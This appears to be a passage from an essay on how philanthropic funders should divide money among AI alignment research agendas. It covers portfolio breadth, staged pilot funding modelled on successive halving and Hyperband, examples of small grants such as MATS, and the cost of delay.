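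Lewars runs an advisory business and a fund, and warns readers to discount the argument accordingly. The essay also gives reasons to prefer one large funder. New funders may poach experienced staff, make worse decisions at first and pay for the same project twice. More independent funders also make it more likely that somebody backs a harmful project. If funders judge independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one approves it is 41% with five funders and 79% with fifteen.

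Having more funders also helps a good but unusual agenda. If each of five funders has an even chance of seeing its value, the chance that at least one does is 97%. Both calculations assume that funders judge independently, and those who hire from the same small circle will do so less. Lewars favours a few large funders, fewer than fifteen, who share their assessments. That seems reasonable for alignment, where most bad projects only waste money but a few, such as work that speeds up dangerous capabilities, could do harm.

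Resolution intends to find other funders once it has shown some success. Until then, its agendas depend on Coefficient Giving continuing to trust one set of leaders.

### The case for breadth

People on both sides of this argument agree that nobody knows which agenda is right. Irving gives this as the reason for Resolution's portfolio. The Alignment Project took the portfolio approach further, drawing more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and making 60 awards. One went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who will study how to set rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, whose training method should make it easier to predict which solution a model reaches. A funder probably would not have found both through one laboratory's contacts.

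Supporters of breadth also believe that new ideas tend to come from small groups. Emergent misalignment and *Condensation* are encouraging examples, but the large studies of team size disagree about whether small teams are more original. The case for breadth doesn't depend on this, because an outsider whose training differs from that of everyone already in the field may have a useful idea as a result, whatever the size of their team.

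An abandoned agenda may also be slow to rebuild. Its researchers take other jobs, and much of what they knew about which approaches fail was never written down. No one seems to have measured how long rebuilding takes in alignment. Some agendas easily survive the loss of their team, as weak-to-strong supervision did after OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team.

Small grants can keep people and ideas available until a larger organisation wants them. Agent foundations research struggled more after MIRI turned to policy in 2024. SFF's 2025 recommendations included $593,000 for Eisenstat's research programme, half through MIRI and half through Ashgro. Resolution then chose to build on his theory.

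A funder might make an exception to the rule against funding groups below minimum viable scale when an agenda would take too long to rebuild. At the earlier budget's rates, two researchers would cost about $320,000 a year. They might have little chance of a result, but if rebuilding the agenda would take two years and superintelligence is three years away, keeping them at work would avoid losing two of those three years. A funder should do this only for an agenda it would plausibly want to expand later, since the same argument could otherwise justify funding every failing project.

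Otherwise, the threshold is a serious objection to funding many groups. Resolution's $160 million could in principle pay for 47 six-person lie-detector groups over two years. Those groups would need 282 researchers, nearly half of the technical field counted in 2025. They would also need 47 people able to lead them, and experienced leaders are already scarce.

Breadth works better when others already pay the fixed costs, as universities do for many of the Alignment Project's 60 projects.

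### Many agendas or many organisations

A funder can concentrate its money on one agenda, one organisation, or both. Many organisations work on emergent misalignment, which is a single agenda. Resolution plans to run many agendas itself, and ARC has mostly been one organisation with one agenda. The Alignment Project funds many organisations to work on a range of agendas.

Funding several agendas protects against one idea turning out to be wrong, while funding several organisations protects against one of them losing its leader, its funder or its access to models. We can compare these benefits using the previous section's invented $12 million example, with its $1 million threshold, by also assuming that each organisation has an independent 20% chance of collapsing before it produces anything, and that each organisation or agenda needs the full $1 million.

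| How the $12m is divided | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One agenda in one organisation | 16% |
| One agenda in four organisations | 19% |
| Four agendas in one organisation | 33% |
| Four agendas in four organisations | 35% |

Most of the gain comes from having more agendas. Putting all four in one organisation lowers the result by only about one percentage point. If sharing an employer halves the set-up cost of each agenda after the first, one organisation could run six agendas and reach 38%, a better result than that of four separate organisations. On these numbers, Resolution's model is a good one.

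The advantage disappears if the agendas become similar. If the four in one organisation all come to depend on a single assumption with a 50% chance of being true, their chance of success falls from 33% to 28%. This loss is much larger than the one from exposing all four to the same collapse. A funder considering a large organisation should therefore check whether its teams could reach different conclusions, and whether a director who disagrees with the leadership keeps a budget.

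The example counts only the chance of one success, so it understates the harm of a collapse. When a large organisation closes, dozens of experienced people may need new employers in the same month, and smaller groups may not have the money to hire them. The work is easier to save if the field has other viable organisations.

A small funder would have little influence over any of this by giving to Resolution, where $1 million would add less than 1% to the grant. It can do more for agendas that the largest funder has missed or cannot support. According to a statement that Lewars quotes, Coefficient Giving can typically point outside donors to grants that it considers two to five times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants its main donors fund. A small funder could ask for those recommendations, but should also look for agendas that Coefficient Giving has never assessed, since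 the recommendations will leave out whatever Coefficient Giving has overlooked.

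## Starting small and adding money in stages

A small funder that looks for agendas nobody has assessed will rarely know which are sound or how much money each needs. One response is to fund in stages, giving a small first sum and making later, larger sums depend on the results of the first. Startup investors often do this. In *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that it is almost impossible to learn the potential of a very new technology except through a sequence of investments. The method suits startups because most fail completely and a few succeed enormously.

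### Successive halving

Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem when they choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. Fully training a model with every combination of settings would take too much compute. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) recommends successive halving, an algorithm that Karnin and colleagues proposed in 2013 for a related problem. It gives every option the same small budget, drops the worse half, doubles the budget for each remaining option and repeats until one is left. In the 2015 paper's experiments, it typically matched the accuracy of simpler methods about ten times faster.

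A funder with $12 million and eight agendas would proceed like this:

| Round | Agendas | Each gets | Each has had so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| 2 | 4 | $1m | $1.5m |
| 3 | 2 | $2m | $3.5m |

Each round costs $4 million. The best agenda ends up with $3.5 million, compared with $1.5 million from an even split. The four agendas that drop out first cost only $2 million in total.

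Starting with small grants works only if they are large enough to produce results. If an agenda needs $1 million before it can produce a result, a smaller first round gives the funder nothing to compare, and it may drop the best agenda by chance. The funder could instead start with four agendas at $1.5 million each and then give two of them another $3 million, but it would have to choose those four without any pilots.

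Doubling also helps when the threshold is unknown. Suppose a funder raises an agenda's total support from $500,000 to $1 million to $2 million, reviewing progress at each stage. If the agenda becomes productive at $1.2 million, the funder overshoots by $800,000 at the last stage. However, at $1 million the agenda may look just like a hopeless one. Likewise, Jamieson and Talwalkar show mathematically that if nobody knows how fast an option improves, no amount of testing can rule out that it will eventually be the best.

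Their analysis also assumes that an option's results don't depend on what the algorithm does. Research groups know that a funder will rank them, so they can choose projects that will look good by the deadline. A group that loses its funding for three months may also lose its staff, whereas a computer can usually pause a training run and resume it later.

### Many short tests or a few long ones

Successive halving doesn't determine how many options to start with. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) calls this the "*n* versus *B*/*n*" problem, where *B* is the budget and *n* the number of options. With fewer options, each gets a longer and more reliable test, but the best option may not be among them.

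Two options with similar final scores need longer tests. If they would end up at 60 and 70, an early comparison is certain to rank them correctly only once each score is within 5 points of its final value.

The Hyperband algorithm deals with this by running successive halving several times with different starting numbers of settings. In one example, the researchers trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with at most 81 passes through the data for each setting. After each round, Hyperband kept about a third of the settings and tripled their training.

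| Settings at the start | Passes each in the first round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 5 |
| 27 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 27 | 2 |
| 5 | 81 | 1 |

The second row worked best here. Hyperband did nearly as well without requiring anyone to choose a row in advance, but it took about five times the work of a single row. On two harder image problems, repeating the version with the most options and the shortest tests did much better than Hyperband, because early results predicted final ones well.

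A fund with $4 million cannot afford to try every row. The field as a whole comes closer, since BlueDot makes many tiny grants while Coefficient Giving puts large sums into a few organisations. But nobody systematically refers the best small projects to the large funders.

### When pilots are worth their cost

Suppose a funder has $12 million and six agendas that look equally good. Only one is sound, and it needs $6 million for a full attempt. If the funder picks two at random and gives each $6 million, it has a one-in-three chance of funding the sound one.

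The funder could instead pay for six $1 million pilots and give the remaining $6 million to the agenda that ranks first. This does better than fully funding two agendas at random only if the pilots rank the sound agenda first more than a third of the time. If the pilots are too small to be informative, the chance of funding the sound agenda is one in six instead of one in three, because the pilots have used up the money for a second full attempt.

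A pilot can be useful even if its signal is weak. Suppose the funder scores each pilot, and luck shifts the scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the sound agenda deserves a score 6 or 7 points above the others, it will come first about a third of the time, and if it deserves a score 10 points above them, about 45% of the time.

If a $1 million pilot is too small to show whether an agenda is sound, fewer and larger pilots may still work. The funder could choose three agendas at random, give each $2 million, and give the remaining $6 million to the best. The sound agenda is among the three half the time. If the pilots then identify it 80% of the time, it gets the remaining $6 million 40% of the time, which is better than the odds of including it when funding two agendas at random.

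Staging also lets a funder keep the second $6 million for something else if all the pilots look poor. The percentages don't include this advantage, but in practice a funder can't be sure that any of the six agendas is sound.

### Which early signs are informative

Experiments can give useful signs within months. The most informative sign is whether an effect survives attempts to disprove it, such as testing it on a second model, using new data or having another group repeat the experiment. Testing at several model sizes also matters, because a method that helps a small model may harm a larger one, as Lee and colleagues found.

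The number of theorems or papers is a poor measure of progress in theoretical research, since correct theorems can still be useless. Better signs of progress are a more exact statement of the goal, a solution to a special case that was expected to be hard, or problems stated clearly enough for outsiders to work on. Critics who understand the work can also report whether the group changes its mind when they find a flaw.

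Even these signs may come late. ARC's agenda took about five years to reach the point where it could fail clearly. A funder who ranked ARC against experimental groups after a six-month first stage would probably have dropped it.

According to Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, some venture capital investors began to give a little money to more startups and to abandon them more readily. Innovations whose prospects can be tested quickly and cheaply then seem to have gained share from complex technologies whose first experiments cost more and reveal less. Staged funding could similarly push alignment research towards measuring effects in small models and away from theory.

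A funder can reduce this bias by ranking theory agendas only against each other and giving them a longer first stage. At the rates in the earlier budget, two theorists cost about $480,000 for 18 months, less than half the cost of a $1 million pilot.

The first stage should also have a question that it can answer, as Timaeus's first grant did. Richardson explains in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that success meant finding out whether the agenda was viable, and that nobody expected major results from $143,200. Evan Hubinger, one of the four people who recommended the grant, had mentored Timaeus's founder Jesse Hoogland, so he already knew more about the applicant than a proposal could show.

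### Project Tailwind

In 2026, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety organisations, because it sees talent as the main bottleneck. The call offers funding in stages, and Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three levels.

| Level | Amount | Duration | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2m | 9 to 18 months | Develop the idea, build a team and test the approach |
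| Seed | $2m to $20m | 18 to 36 months | Launch and scale the organisation |
| Scale | $20m to over $200m | None given | Found a large organisation or expand a proven one |

At the earlier budget's rates, $200,000 over nine months would support fewer than two people, while $2 million over 18 months would support about eight. So $200,000 is enough to test an idea, but not enough to reach minimum viable scale for most experimental agendas. Individuals can apply for pre-seed money before they have a legal entity, which lets them postpone part of the fixed cost until the idea has shown some promise.

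A founder who used each period in full would reach the third level after 27 to 54 months. But founders can skip levels or apply for the next one early, perhaps within three months if an idea is going well. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Resolution started at the top level, though $52 million of its grant depends on hiring and compute needs. Those conditions depend mainly on whether Resolution can use the money, which is easier to judge than whether its research is right.

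The best evidence on funding in fixed stages comes from American grants to small companies. *Nurturing America's Seed Fund*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the current award limits as $305,000 for Phase I and $2 million for Phase II. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied ranked applicants to the Department of Energy's grant program and found that an early-stage award roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. It also increased patents and revenue, especially for companies short of money.

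The larger Phase II grants did much less. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, in which Howell summarises this research, reports no measurable effect from them except a small increase in citation-weighted patents. Almost 40% of Phase I winners never applied for Phase II, and Howell found signs of adverse selection, meaning that those who applied tended to be less promising. This problem may be milder for alignment groups because they have fewer alternatives to philanthropy. Still, a funder shouldn't assume that every group worth a second grant will apply for one.

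### Who pays for the next stage

A small fund may be able to pay for a pilot but not for the work that follows. EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund, expects most of that fund's grants to be below $150,000 and none to exceed about $1 million for now. As EA Funds argues, large grants to established organisations depend on somebody having made the small grants that got those organisations started, but a successful pilot then needs another funder, such as Coefficient Giving.

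Money for later stages may not arrive. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf model this risk and find that investors who expect future funding to be scarce shift to less innovative companies. A larger sum at the start protects a venture against a shortage, but the investor loses some of the benefit of being able to stop funding it. Roth's *Flexibility Versus Agency* (2018) adds that raising more of the money at the start can lower a project's total cost.

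Before paying for a pilot, a small funder could ask a larger one what evidence would persuade it to fund the work afterward. If the larger funder gives no answer, it may be better to save for a single grant that is large enough without further funding.

### Small grants that grew

Coefficient Giving's favourite example of a small early bet is MATS, a training programme. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) traces MATS to a $250,000 grant in 2019, when it was a side project of some students. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows.

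Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* describes the $250,000 as support for two professors who taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction" and wanted to expand student research and start a speaker series, but it doesn't mention alignment. A second grant followed in 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, and Open Philanthropy later paid for a two-month alignment programme. The later amounts come from Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* and MATS's *Financial Transparency*. The table leaves out some grants in between.

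| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | $250,000 | Student education on catastrophic risks |
| January 2021 | $1.5m over two years | The same, with fellowships and career support |
| After May 2021 | $195,000 | A two-month alignment programme |
| June 2024 | $3.4m | Two rounds of MATS |
| 2025 | $20.0m | Donations to MATS from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures |

Funding in 2025 was 80 times the first grant. MATS reports that it has trained 446 fellows, that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded organisations in the field, including Timaeus and Apollo Research. Some would have done so anyway, since MATS accepts only 4 to 7% of applicants. The first grant was not strictly a pilot, because it funded a group of people who only later thought of a training programme for alignment researchers. A funder with strict criteria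 for speaker series and student research might have missed this opportunity.

Manifund lists other projects that grew from small grants. Neuronpedia received its first $2,500 in 2023 for an interpretability game and became a set of research tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. A $25,000 grant paid for six months of work by Joseph Bloom, who released a widely used software library and now leads model transparency at AISI.

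### Small grants that led nowhere

These are all successes that funders chose to publicise. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) gives a fairer sample. Sempere followed up 23 grants, averaging about $35,000, from two consecutive rounds. The grants funded alignment work and other projects, including a community centre in Moscow.

| Outcome | Grants |
|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 |
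| As expected | 5 |
| Worse than hoped | 3 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 |
| Very little information | 6 |

Between 48% and 74% of the grants met expectations, depending on how the last row is counted. This range doesn't measure how many were worth their cost. Sempere relied mostly on quick public searches, left out five grants because of conflicts of interest, and found that some people with no visible output had produced unpublished work. A funder in a hurry to decide whether to add money could therefore mistake unpublished progress for failure. People who had done similar work before did significantly better, so an applicant's past work can serve as a pilot that the funder doesn't have to pay for.

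In July 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to make a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. In the online discussion *Review of past grants*, the main evaluator said the grant looked bad in retrospect because it had produced nothing of high quality. Fund staff said they had not split the payment into stages. They said they would probably tie a similar grant to concrete criteria now, but warned that agreeing on the criteria could double the evaluation time.

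Splitting a grant of this size into stages may not be worthwhile. The evaluator estimated that $100,000 buys two to five months of competent engineering at market pay. Half of it would buy one to two and a half months, which is little time to show results. It makes more sense to treat the whole $100,000 as the first stage and be strict about whether to fund a second.

A funder can sometimes learn something about the minimum viable scale from a failed project at very little cost. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, a blogger's follow-up of small grants in many fields, describes a neuroscientist who found that a project needed more work than the programme could realistically fund, and returned the money.

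### The cost of waiting

MATS took more than five years to grow from its first grant to $20 million a year. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, slow funding stages could use up most of the time when alignment results can still affect how people build it.

To see how much this matters in the six-agenda example, suppose this period has a 2% chance of ending each month, and so an even chance of ending within about 34 months. The table compares running pilots first with immediately funding two agendas chosen at random. The time lost is how much the pilot stage delays the sound agenda's result.

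| Time lost | Chance results still matter, relative to no delay | Pilots must rank the sound agenda first more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 33% of the time |
| 3 months | 94% | 35% |
| 12 months | 78% | 42% |
| 24 months | 62% | 54% |

A year's delay therefore weakens the case for pilots but doesn't eliminate it. The time lost is also shorter than the pilot stage, because the winning group keeps what it built during the pilot.

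Supporters of staging reply that stages can be shortened. Much of the delay comes from waiting for decisions, and funders can shorten that wait without giving researchers less time. Coefficient Giving approved Tsimerman's $10 million 12 days after the first conversation, and its typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. A funder can also review a nine-month pilot after six months, so that the next payment arrives before the first runs out.

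Shortening the research itself is riskier. In the example, a three-month pilot that ranks the sound agenda first 36% of the time gives a 34% chance of reaching it in time. A year-long pilot that does so 60% of the time gives a 47% chance. AI agents can produce some experimental results sooner, but they help less with agendas that are hard to score. For those agendas, a funder worried about time may do better to skip the pilot and fund people whose earlier work has served the same purpose.
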